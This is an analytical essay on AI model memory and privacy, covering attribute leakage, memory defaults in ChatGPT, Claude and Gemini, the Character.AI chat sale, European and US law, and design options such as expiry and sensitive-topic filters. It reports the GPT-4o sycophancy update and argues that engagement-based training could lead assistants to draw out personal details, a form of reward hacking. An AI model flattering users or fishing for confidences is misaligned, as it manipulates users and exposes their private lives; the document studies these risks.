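Violation counts any attribute that is ever revealed, so it grows with use. If a model has probability *p* of revealing an attribute in one message, the probability that it reveals it at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1 in 400 chance per message becomes nearly 1 in 10 over 40 messages. GPT-5's violations rose in this way, from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40, and to 25.1 per cent with five attempts at each. This is the right measure for secrets, because a single message is enough to tell Ruth's landlord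 about her hearing.

The numbers have some weaknesses. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 decide which attributes were inappropriate by playing people with three different attitudes to privacy, and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. No real people judged the attributes. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make no sense on their own and that the published dataset lacks many of its labels. In practice, a user who reads a draft can also delete the divorce case before sending it, so the danger is greatest when an assistant sends messages without showing them to anyone.

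Telling GPT-5 to include only what was strictly necessary did not solve the problem, because it then revealed less of everything, including what the recipient needed. Training may work better. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that, with special training, the share of attributes a small model leaked after 48 tasks fell from about 26 per cent to less than 5 per cent. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training to be helpful could make a model start volunteering private memories where they didn't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

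### Could training teach an assistant to invite confidences?

Training for helpfulness may make a model careless with a user's record, and training for popularity might also lead it to add to that record. A system rewarded when people enjoy a conversation, or come back for another, could learn to draw out personal details because people enjoy confiding. This would be a case of what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. Evidence supports some steps of this argument, but others are inferences.

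There is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce unwanted behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The few users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, so the company released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

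This account is OpenAI's own judgment of what went wrong, since it had changed several things at once, including memory. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. That is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that the effect varies by model.

The evidence is mixed on whether people enjoy conversations more when an assistant remembers them and they confide in it. Sumida and colleagues found a small statistical link between feeling remembered and enjoying the conversation, which ran through comfort with disclosing. But in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, access to earlier chats did not make a model more likeable or engaging. There is better evidence, though mostly from simulations, that mentioning a remembered detail draws out further details.

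The last step, that training would find and strengthen this behaviour, is an inference. None of these studies trained a model on return visits and then counted the personal questions it asked. Suppose an assistant gives Ruth a recipe and ends with either "Enjoy your dinner" or "Enjoy your dinner. How did the hearing test go?" If 40 users in 100 come back the next day after the first ending and 42 after the second, training on return visits will favour the second, although the recipe is the same. These numbers are invented, but a difference that small would be easy to detect over millions of conversations.

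*Beyond Small Talk* compared eight models with human supporters, and all eight scored higher on behaviour that encourages the user to stay engaged. Training that rewarded engagement could explain this, but so could a tendency to offer more help.

One objection to this whole argument is that good help also brings people back. Patients return to a doctor who remembers their history, and nobody takes this as a sign of manipulation. A company that ignored return visits would lose some of its best evidence that its product is useful. Return visits might even be a better guide than instant ratings, since someone who follows flattering but bad advice may regret it and leave. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

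A return visit is no evidence of manipulation, as this objection says, but rewarding return visits is still unsafe because the reward is the same whether Ruth came back for the recipe or for the question about her hearing. Some of the best help would also reduce her visits. If the assistant persuades her to talk to her husband about her fears, she may no longer need to discuss them with it every evening. A developer could look for the problem directly by checking whether, as training goes on, a model asks more personal questions whose answers would not improve its help.

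### Who else can use the record

Advertising would give companies another reason to want detailed records. Captain Compliance's *The Secrets You Tell a Chatbot Are Becoming a Product Feature*, an article by a seller of privacy software that draws on reporting by Axios, reports that Meta may use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the advertisements they see. Meta says it leaves out certain sensitive subjects, including health, politics and religion. This exclusion may protect people less than they expect, because everyday requests can reveal sensitive facts. A search for quiet restaurants, for example, could hint at a health condition without obviously being about health. The article also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who fears that the more a system knows about someone, the more easily it can make "escalating requests for private details"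 without seeming unnatural.

A record can also become evidence. Suppose Ruth loses her job and claims that the school failed to make allowances for her hearing. The school's lawyers might ask a court to order the release of her chats, including the one where she wrote that she hadn't told the school. The same record might help her by showing that she was already struggling to hear in March. Strong security wouldn't prevent the release, because the company can read the record and has to obey a valid order.

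Security matters against thieves, but a stolen record is harder to remedy than a stolen card number, because Ruth can cancel a card but can't change her medical history. Kaneko and colleagues also found that a stronger model could infer more from the same record than the assistant that wrote it, so a thief who keeps a copy could learn more from it as models improve.

A company may also fail and sell its users' records. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for sale. Its characters had acted as friends, romantic partners and therapists, so many of the chats were very personal. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to a release by California's attorney general summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).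 The company had linked each chat to the user's profile and given risk scores to users it had flagged.

The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million the day after it was formed. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on a name. Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

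The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They argued that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data, according to the headline of Constantin's article *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). Many of them had earlier proposed nine conditions to protect users. The journalist Luis Rijo found that the company's standard contract left out all nine (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). He also reported that the agreement with Smirks and Pangs required a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent, and that its privacy promises ended once the sale closed (*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026).

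Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), gives the price as more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Users' information will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the hearing is on 7 and 8 December 2026.

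Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their characters and chat histories. This benefits people who value that continuity, which they would have lost if everything had been deleted. But adults who confided in one company will now have their chats held by another that they did not choose. The exclusion of minors probably depends on the ages people gave when they signed up. If so, the buyer would also get the chats of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 18.

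## What do current assistants store by default, and what do the rules require?

What a buyer, a court or a thief could learn from Ruth's record depends on what her assistant kept. If she has never changed its settings, the assistant's memory default determines what it stores, uses and mentions about her. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have memory on for most new users, but they treat sensitive subjects and deleted conversations differently.

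### The settings of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

For personal accounts in late 2026, the main settings are:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is memory on for a new user? | Yes, except in the EU (as of 2025) | Yes | Yes |
| What does it draw on? | Past chats, saved memories, the user's instructions, files, connected apps | Chats and tasks run in the cloud | Past chats, plus Google apps if the user connects them |
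| Does it keep sensitive subjects, such as health? | It may | Only if the user opts in | It may |
| What can the user see and edit? | A summary that may omit details | Every topic it has saved | A summary |
| Does deleting a chat stop the assistant using what it learned there? | Not always | No | Yes |
| How long does the company keep a temporary chat? | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |

ChatGPT's default is the least certain. BGR, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that saved memories were on everywhere except the EU. OpenAI's current help page explains how to turn memory off, but not whether new accounts start with it on.

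Google is clearer about Gemini. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* states that memory is on by default in the UK, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports the same for the European launch. Users have to opt in before Gemini personalises its replies with their email, photos or search history. According to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, answering "Not now" to that offer leaves the setting for past chats on, though a user could easily believe they had declined all personalisation.

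The biggest difference concerns sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude does not save subjects such as health, race, religious beliefs or politics by default. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows the user a notice with the option to allow such entries. If the user accepts, another notice appears each time Claude saves something sensitive, and turning the setting off later removes those entries. On an old version of the mobile app, which can't show the notice, Claude saves nothing sensitive. Claude also refuses to save some things even on request, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

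This protection covers Claude's memory but not the conversations themselves. Ruth's message about her ear would stay in her chat history, and if she had a paid plan, Claude could find it again when she asked about an earlier conversation.

Suppose Ruth regrets the remark and deletes the March conversation. Gemini then stops using what she said there. In ChatGPT, a separately saved memory can remain, so OpenAI advises deleting the memory, the chat and any other source of the same information, such as an uploaded file. Claude also keeps its memory entry until she deletes it separately. Anthropic's older memory system removed deleted conversations from its summary within a day, so the new one protects users less on this point. Claude does list every topic it has saved, whereas a detail missing from ChatGPT's summary may still influence its replies.

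Temporary chats, which Claude calls incognito chats, don't add to memory in any of the three products. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that they can still use existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalised version before her first message. If she later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and can add to memory. Claude's incognito chats are stricter, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, because they ignore existing memory and the user can't convert them into normal chats. They still have access to preferences she has written in her profile.

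The retention periods in the table have exceptions. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores attached to it for up to seven. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says Google keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals. Ordinary chats last much longer than temporary ones. ChatGPT keeps them until the user deletes them, while Gemini deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks another period.

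OpenAI and Anthropic reverse the default for some organisations. Claude's memory is off for companies on its Team and Enterprise plans until an administrator turns it on. OpenAI disables its newest memory feature in ChatGPT for Healthcare and warns that its agreement on protected health information does not cover that feature. A hospital therefore starts with more cautious memory settings than a patient who describes the same illness from a personal account.

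### What ChatGPT kept about 65 people

Help pages describe what an assistant may store. To find out what ChatGPT had actually stored, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular users for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Nearly all were from Europe or the United States, and each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. They used their right of access under European data protection law to get copies of their data from OpenAI, then donated them to the researchers.

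The files showed each time ChatGPT had written to its list of saved memories and which message had prompted it. The researchers found 2,050 entries from 65 participants, an average of about 32 each. In conversations that produced any entries, roughly one message in eleven prompted an entry.

Users had asked for only 84 of the entries, or 4 per cent. ChatGPT added the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". The search words they give as examples are all English, but some participants wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. However, it would have to have missed hundreds before we could say that users controlled what went on the list.

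About 7 per cent of the entries (151) contained information that European law treats as especially sensitive, and most of these concerned health. Of the 65 people, 35 had at least one such entry. OpenAI said in its documentation that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. Even if all 84 requests had been for sensitive entries, ChatGPT would still have saved 67 sensitive entries without being asked.

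These counts are approximate. GPT-4o labelled the entries, and on a sample of 100, its labels for personal and sensitive data matched human readers' labels 73 per cent of the time on average. When only a small share of entries is sensitive, that rate of disagreement could change the total considerably. The finding that ChatGPT saved some health information without being told to is more reliable than the exact number.

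The researchers also looked for entries describing a user's mental states, which they call psychological memories. One recorded a fear of failure, "particularly related to making major career decisions". They found such content in 52 per cent of entries, but 73 per cent of those recorded a desire, a category broad enough to include wanting to eat better. Emotions appeared in 153 entries, about 7 per cent of the total, and 30 of the 65 people had at least one such entry. ChatGPT seems to have recorded what people were trying to do more than how they felt, as we would expect of a tool meant to help with their projects.

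### How accurate were the entries?

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84 per cent of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. They report this as 84 per cent of memories being "directly grounded" in what users had said, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. A memory can reuse a person's words and still get the meaning wrong, and some of the matching words may have come from memories that ChatGPT itself had written. When the researchers compared memories only with the message that prompted them, the average overlap was 47 per cent.

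In a separate and more useful check of meaning, GPT-4o judged that 77 per cent of the entries repeated or paraphrased something in the user's history and another 14 per cent followed logically from it. It rated 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT recorded that a user liked Nirvana after the user asked for bands like Nirvana. Some entries rated unsupported may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not see.

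Most entries were accurate, but nearly one in ten, or about three per person, had little or no visible support. An error about somebody's health matters much more than one about Nirvana because it could affect advice for months, particularly if the user doesn't know the entry exists.

The study covers ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, not the newer background process. To estimate what a less selective memory would contain, Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory and ran them on thousands of messages, most of which had produced no entry. The share of entries with personal data rose from 28 per cent to between 32 and 35 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the increase because the researchers had first removed messages without personal information, except those from which ChatGPT had made a memory.

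They also built Attribution Shield, a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 questions, human readers judged nearly all the new versions more private and found that about nine in ten still got a useful answer. But the rewritten question still hints that the user smokes cannabis, and a memory system could infer this from several similar questions, much as the assistants in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations inferred people's circumstances from ordinary requests.

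### The developers' own standards

AI companies also publish standards for how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells its models to respect users' ties to other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Claude's constitution allows Claude to give emotional support while helping the person find support elsewhere. It also tells Claude not to help collect users' data illegally, even if a business building on Claude instructs it to.

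These standards mainly concern what a model says or does in a conversation. They can help decide whether an assistant should keep asking Ruth about her fears or suggest that she talk to her husband. They help less with whether the software should have saved those fears, which is largely a product design decision.

OpenAI comes closer to a standard for the record itself in its account of ChatGPT's new memory. It says good memory carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences, and stays up to date. It tests the first by asking questions that depend on a fact about the user and rewarding replies that use the fact correctly. It treats restraint only as one of the user's preferences, such as "don't bring up Stan again".

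A system could score perfectly on these measures while keeping much more about Ruth than she would want. It could also mention her ear in every relevant conversation, as long as she never objected. OpenAI may test for such things privately, but its published criteria give developers no reason to leave out a useful detail. With Claude's default for sensitive subjects, Anthropic does choose to leave out some useful details, accepting that Claude will sometimes give worse health advice because it has not kept what the user said.

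### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept very similar rules after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Dash and colleagues counted personal data in 28 per cent of the 2,050 entries they studied, but legally all of the entries were personal data, because each belonged to somebody's account.

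Under the data minimisation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may process only data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Article 25 applies this to default settings. Unless the user chooses otherwise, the company must limit how much data it collects, what it does with them and how long it keeps them to what each specific purpose requires.

How strict these rules are depends on how the company describes its purpose. The company doesn't need to keep the remark about Ruth's ear to shorten an email. But if the purpose is to personalise all her future conversations, almost any detail could be useful, and minimisation rules out very little. The GDPR also requires purposes to be specific and explicit, which should prevent a company from choosing one so broad that it justifies keeping everything. A regulator would still have to decide whether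 "personalisation" is specific enough.

In the EU and the UK, Google's privacy notice for Gemini gives the company's contract with the user as the legal basis for answering questions, but consent as the basis for Memory. A company could argue that remembering is part of the service because people expect a personal assistant to know them, but the notice makes that argument harder to make for Gemini. Consent under the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act. In the *Planet49* case of 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count, and a memory setting that is on by default looks similar.

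Google's default and its stated legal basis are compatible if Google asks users to agree before Gemini starts learning from their chats. A switch the user has never touched would not be enough. Google could also argue that it doesn't need consent, because the same notice lists using past conversations to give more relevant answers among its "legitimate interests". But that legal basis is not sufficient for sensitive data.

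Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religious beliefs, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless an exception applies. For an assistant's memory, the obvious exception is the user's explicit consent. Claude's default fits this rule best because the user has to switch on sensitive topics separately. Gemini's fits it worst because memory starts switched on and, as Google tells users, may draw on sensitive information from their chats. If ChatGPT's memory is still off by default in the EU, turning it on could count as consent, as long as OpenAI makes clear that the memory may include subjects such as health. xAI avoided the problem at first by leaving out the EU and the UK when it launched memory for its assistant Grok in April 2025.

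Even a careful filter for sensitive subjects may not satisfy Article 9. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice considered a law requiring officials' declarations of interests to appear online. Publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, and the court held that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact are themselves sensitive. By the same reasoning, a record that never mentions Ruth's hearing could still contain health data if it noted that she asks for quiet restaurants and venues with equipment for hearing aids.

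Other people's secrets are an even harder problem. If Ruth asks her assistant how to help Daniel, the colleague who is sick with dread before parents' evenings, its memory may store a fact about Daniel's health. Ruth's consent doesn't cover him, and he doesn't know the entry exists. The GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes, but that exemption protects Ruth, not the company that keeps the record. Claude's memory is meant to include "the people and places in your work and life", so such entries must be common, and no exception in Article 9 clearly fits them.

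European users have strong rights over their records. They can demand a copy, have errors corrected and ask for deletion. The study of ChatGPT's memories was possible because the right to a copy works in practice. But users must exercise these rights themselves, so the rights do little for someone who doesn't know what the assistant has kept.

### American state laws

New York and California have two of the earliest US laws on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025 and January 2026 respectively. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires operators to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California requires operators to tell users this when they might otherwise be misled. It also requires extra protection for users the operator knows are minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a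 break.

New York's law includes memory in its definition of a companion chatbot. The definition covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three. An assistant that remembered Ruth's hearing test and asked, unprompted, how she felt about it would behave much like this. But the law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and a general-purpose assistant might qualify for that exemption. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include some general-purpose assistants.

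These laws mainly address the risk that a user will be harmed during a conversation or mistake the chatbot for a person. Even where they apply, they don't limit what a companion chatbot may store or require memory to be off by default, so an operator could comply with every reminder and safety procedure and still build as detailed a record as it liked.

General privacy laws regulate the record more closely. Maryland's, which has applied to companies' data processing since April 2026, is one of the strictest. Even with the consumer's consent, a company may collect or process sensitive data, including health data, only when this is strictly necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested. If Ruth asks for a restaurant where she can hear her father, using what she says about her ear is clearly necessary. The company would find it much harder to argue that it needed to keep the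 remark in March, when she had only asked for a shorter email, unless she had also asked the assistant to remember her.

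## Which memory defaults should an aligned assistant adopt?

Companies can legally decide much of what an assistant remembers, and their choice stays in effect for users who never open the settings. How much a default matters therefore depends on how many users keep it.

### Do people keep defaults?

Defaults generally sway people towards the preselected option, though not always. Jon Jachimowicz and three colleagues pooled 58 experiments with 73,675 people. According to a summary by Columbia Business School, preselecting an option shifted decisions by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, about 63 per cent would choose an option when it was preselected and 37 per cent when the alternative was. But *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) points out that the pooled effects ranged from −0.5 to 2, so some defaults backfired.

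The evidence on whether defaults affect privacy choices is divided. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) varied the wording and preset answer of an online privacy question. Depending on the wording, 44 to 60 per cent of people agreed when doing nothing counted as refusing, compared with 77 to 89 per cent when it counted as agreeing. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) found no evidence of a default effect in their preregistered replication, *Defaults versus framing*. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the result as a failure to replicate in its entry *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*.

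A company can also weaken a default it dislikes. In *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, the legal scholar Lauren Willis argued that "don't track me" defaults would probably be too easy to dislodge, because firms that profit from online tracking would press people to give them up. Similarly, turning memory off by default does little to protect users if the assistant asks them every week to turn it on.

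*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on memory settings. The researchers gave 15 regular AI users a mock account and a personal message to send, then asked them to imagine they didn't want the assistant to keep it. Only three found the page for managing memories. Seven typed a request to forget into the chat, and two deleted the conversation. People might do better with a product they know, but these participants already knew there was something to remove. People may therefore keep memory defaults more because they can't find the alternative than because they are content with them.

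### One message, two replies

Suppose Nadia, a sales manager, asks her assistant in April to help her write to her boss. She has had a miscarriage, needs two weeks off and can't make a planned trip to Lyon. She adds that she has another hospital appointment on 9 July and that she prefers to travel by train. At the end of June she types, "Plan me three working days in Lyon from 8 July."

Suppose a user mentions in an April message that she had a miscarriage and that she is busy on the 9th of a later month. When she then asks for help planning a trip, the assistant should book trains and point out that she is busy on the 9th, without opening with the suggestion that she may want a gentle schedule after her miscarriage. A default that keeps the whole message could lead the assistant to bring up the miscarriage, and one that discards the whole message would lose the date.

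### Off, on, or only on request

With memory off, the assistant won't remind Nadia of the miscarriage or warn her about the appointment, though she may still mention the appointment herself. In the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, assistants without memory asked open questions in 14.2 per cent of their replies, compared with 10.7 per cent with memory. If the assistant asks whether it should plan around anything, Nadia can say that she is busy on the 9th without saying why.

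Turning memory off by default mainly hurts people who rely on continuity, such as the disabled users who were glad not to explain their bodies again. A company that does this to protect them has decided for them that an unwanted reminder is worse than having to repeat themselves. Users are free to turn memory on, but if most people can't find the setting, many of those who would benefit will go without.

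The company could instead ask each new user whether to turn memory on, with neither answer preselected. When Johnson and colleagues made people pick an answer, 71 to 89 per cent agreed, about as many as when agreement was the default. If the same is true of memory, an "off" default would exclude many people who would have said yes. Asking users respects their choice better than a preset answer does, but asking only at the start isn't enough, because a new user can't know what she will confide a year later.

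Leaving memory on and providing controls keeps all the benefits, but it requires Nadia to foresee a June travel plan while writing a painful email in April. She probably wouldn't learn that the miscarriage was in her record until the assistant brought it up. Even people who delete things aren't sure it worked. One of Xu and colleagues' participants deleted both the memory and the conversation to "cover my bases" and still wondered whether the assistant could use the information.

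Better controls would help. Many people ask the assistant to forget something, so that request should delete the entry and display a confirmation. Akbulut and colleagues also want people to be able to find and redact what they have shared, so that they have a remedy if they no longer endorse a disclosure. Such controls should accompany any default, but they can't replace a good one, because they help only after the assistant has stored something.

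Saving memories only on request gives users more say. Many of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to give explicit consent before a system creates a memory. This default would be a large change from current practice. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had asked for 4.64 per cent of them, close to the 4 per cent in the study by Dash and colleagues. If people kept asking this rarely, the new default would prevent about 95 per cent of entries, though they would presumably ask more often once they knew nothing else was saved.

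Under this default, Nadia's record would leave out her miscarriage, but it would also leave out her preference for trains unless she thought to ask the assistant to save it. The assistant could offer to save such details, but it should limit its offers to ordinary ones like the train preference. Asking whether to remember her miscarriage could be very hurtful, especially while she is trying to finish an email.

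Another possibility is a profile that users fill in themselves. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, one version of the assistant had only users' questionnaire answers. Participants rated this version 0.94 points more personalised than the control version, compared with 0.80 for the version that remembered their conversations. So an assistant can seem to know someone without collecting details from conversation. However, the questionnaire typically took 26 minutes, and few users would complete it without being paid, as the participants were.

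### Leaving out sensitive topics

An assistant could refuse to save certain kinds of details. To find out which kinds people want left out, Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted these into 15 categories. Some, such as health and religious or political beliefs, resemble the categories in privacy law, but others do not, including negative self-image, loneliness or shame, and conflicts with friends or colleagues. The categories may overlap, since a miscarriage belongs under intimate bodily information and arguably also under adverse life events.

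They then built Fence, software that checks each message against these categories and keeps the whole conversation out of memory if it finds a match. All 15 categories are protected by default, and users can switch any of them off or exempt a single conversation. Of the 15 participants who tried it, 12 found the memory's behaviour easier to understand than in an ordinary account, and 10 trusted it more. Mental effort did not fall significantly. These are first impressions from an hour-long session with people who had already wanted an AI to forget something, so they are weak evidence about users who have never worried about it.

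Fence would prevent both the bad reply to Nadia and the good one, because the trains and the appointment were in the same conversation as the miscarriage. One participant similarly complained that a long-running chat can hold months or years of unrelated context. Another suggested removing only the sensitive part. For Nadia, the software could save "prefers trains" and "unavailable on 9 July" and leave out the reason. This is probably the best way to handle her message, although several such neutral entries together can still hint at what was left out.

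The software will also make mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested four models on 1,300 messages that three of the researchers had labelled. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best at finding sensitive content, caught 94 per cent of the researchers' labels, but about a third of the labels it applied did not match theirs. The researchers agreed with one another least about adverse life events. Needless protection is usually the less harmful error, since Nadia would only have to repeat a sentence, but it can be a nuisance. One participant pointed out that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past.

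A more serious objection is that leaving health out of memory by default makes assistants worse for people who are ill. Someone with diabetes shouldn't have to explain it every time she asks for a recipe. When a subject first becomes relevant, the assistant should show a notice that lets her permanently turn on memory for that subject, much as Claude already does for sensitive topics as a group. She would need to accept only once, and Nadia could ignore the notice.

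Xu and colleagues call for shared policies on what AI should not remember, so that individuals don't have to protect themselves after the fact. Such policies would also spare people from learning each product's rules. But the study's participants disagreed about what was sensitive. One wasn't concerned about race or religion, which a stranger could readily know, while another wanted the assistant to get to know her "a little bit". Shared policies therefore work better as a starting point than as fixed rules.

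### Separate memories

An assistant can also keep a separate memory for each project or part of life, so that what someone says about her marriage never comes up when she is working on a spreadsheet. People already try to do this themselves. One companion-app user interviewed by Guo, He and Quan (2026) in *Before Bringing It Up* had opened a new conversation specifically to keep a personal problem out of a new task, and objected when the assistant mentioned it anyway.

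The tests by Pulipaka and colleagues show how often information from one part of a user's life distorts a model's answer about another, and separate memories would prevent many of those failures. But the tests also count some use of information across subjects as good personalisation. Strict separation would prevent that too, even for facts such as a food allergy that matter at home, at work and on holiday.

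Separate memories would also handle Nadia's case poorly. She mentioned the miscarriage in an email to her boss, so it would be in her work memory, where the assistant could draw on it when handling the travel request. If the software moved that detail to a health memory because of its subject, the appointment would probably go too, and the assistant would miss the clash with her travel. Separate memories work well for people whose conversations divide neatly, such as a consultant with two clients, but private troubles often come up because they interfere with work.

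### Expiry and the promise to forget

The practical consequences of an event such as a miscarriage change within months, so a memory system could delete entries about such events after, say, 60 days unless the user renews them. The entry about Nadia's miscarriage would then be gone by the end of June. The entry about the 9 July appointment could last until 10 July, when the appointment is over. Lasting facts such as an allergy should not expire on the same schedule, or the assistant will eventually recommend a restaurant where the user can't eat safely.

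Expiry also limits how large a record can grow. If an assistant saves *k* entries a month and deletes each one after *T* months, the record levels off at about *kT* entries. An assistant that saves five entries a month and keeps each for six months will hold about 30, however long the person uses it. The limit holds only if the system also deletes whatever it derived from an expired entry. Otherwise the information can remain in, for example, a summary that still describes Nadia as "going through a difficult year."

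None of the trials of assistants with memory tested expiry, so the case for it rests mainly on this reasoning and on complaints about stale memories. Guo and colleagues' interviewees made several. One had been in a low mood, and two days later her companion app sent her the message "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke. Another had asked for something iced, and the app reminded him not to have cold drinks.

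Promising to forget also carries a risk. People were more comfortable answering emotional questions from a chatbot that introduced itself as a forgetful stranger, at least at a first meeting, and one participant in the Fence study said that automatic protection made the assistant feel "much safer". If this comfort leads people to confide more while the company keeps logs, the promise leaves them worse informed about the risk they are taking. Fence deletes protected conversations from its own database after 24 hours by default, but Xu and colleagues explicitly left out what the provider of the underlying model might keep.

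Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, an opinion article for a professional association of privacy specialists, that along with the visible chat, those logs may include the hidden steps in which a chatbot searches its memory of a user and adds what it finds to the prompt. A detail could therefore survive in the logs of every conversation that drew on it. An honest interface would show Nadia the date after which the assistant won't use her message and the date until which the company will keep a copy. This is less comforting than seeing the message vanish, and some people will say less because of it, but they should be free to make that decision knowing the facts.

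Memory defaults also can't control what a company does with its logs. The article describes a model law from the Consumer Federation of America, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which dozens of civil society groups have endorsed. Among other things, it addresses companies using chatbots' inferences for advertising, selling or sharing chat logs, and classifying users' personalities without being asked. Such limits would protect Nadia even if the memory system failed to forget, so they complement a good default.

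### Using a detail without saying it aloud

If a detail stays in the record, the assistant still has to decide whether to use it and whether to mention it. Guo and colleagues treat permission to keep a detail, to use it and to mention it as separate. They wrote instructions, called Reconsider, that have a model check whether a remembered detail is still true, whether the user has permitted its use, whether it adds anything and suits the moment, and how much of it is needed. The model then ignores the detail, uses it silently, mentions it or asks first.

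They compared replies with and without these instructions in 400 pairs, covering 80 scenarios and five models. Two AI judges preferred the replies with the instructions by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. For two of the models, from the GPT and Claude families, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The judges' scores also varied with the family of the model they were judging, and no users rated the replies. The evidence that the instructions work is therefore preliminary, but the distinctions are useful for Nadia's trip. The assistant can use her preference for trains without mentioning it, mention that she is busy on the 9th, and ignore the miscarriage.

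If an assistant asks before using a sensitive memory, the question has to leave the detail out. "Would you like me to take your miscarriage into account?" reminds the user of the miscarriage as surely as a statement would. The assistant could instead ask, "Is there anything you'd like me to plan around?"

Silent use avoids the painful reminder, and people don't seem to find it unsettling. Akbulut and colleagues told their assistant to use memories subtly, and participants found it no creepier than the version without memory. But silence can hide what the system knows and how it is acting on it. Suppose the assistant says nothing about the miscarriage but leaves both of Nadia's evenings free so that she can rest. She might have wanted to take a client to dinner. If the assistant had given its reason, she could have told it that she was fine. Without that explanation, she has no way of knowing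 that the plan is based on an assumption about her health.

This suggests allowing silent use only when the user would expect the detail to shape the answer. Nadia would expect the assistant to consider her preference for trains, but not to plan her evenings around her miscarriage. The assistant shouldn't use a sensitive detail, even silently, unless she raises it or leaving it out would put her at serious risk. For everything else, a button under the reply could list the memory entries the assistant used, so that she could check them without having to read about them each time. The list would have to be complete, which OpenAI doesn't promise for the sources ChatGPT shows.

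How cautious the assistant should be about mentioning something depends on how much worse an unwelcome mention is than a welcome one is good. If *p* is the chance that Nadia would welcome the mention, *b* the benefit if she does and *c* the harm if she doesn't, then mentioning it is worthwhile only if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

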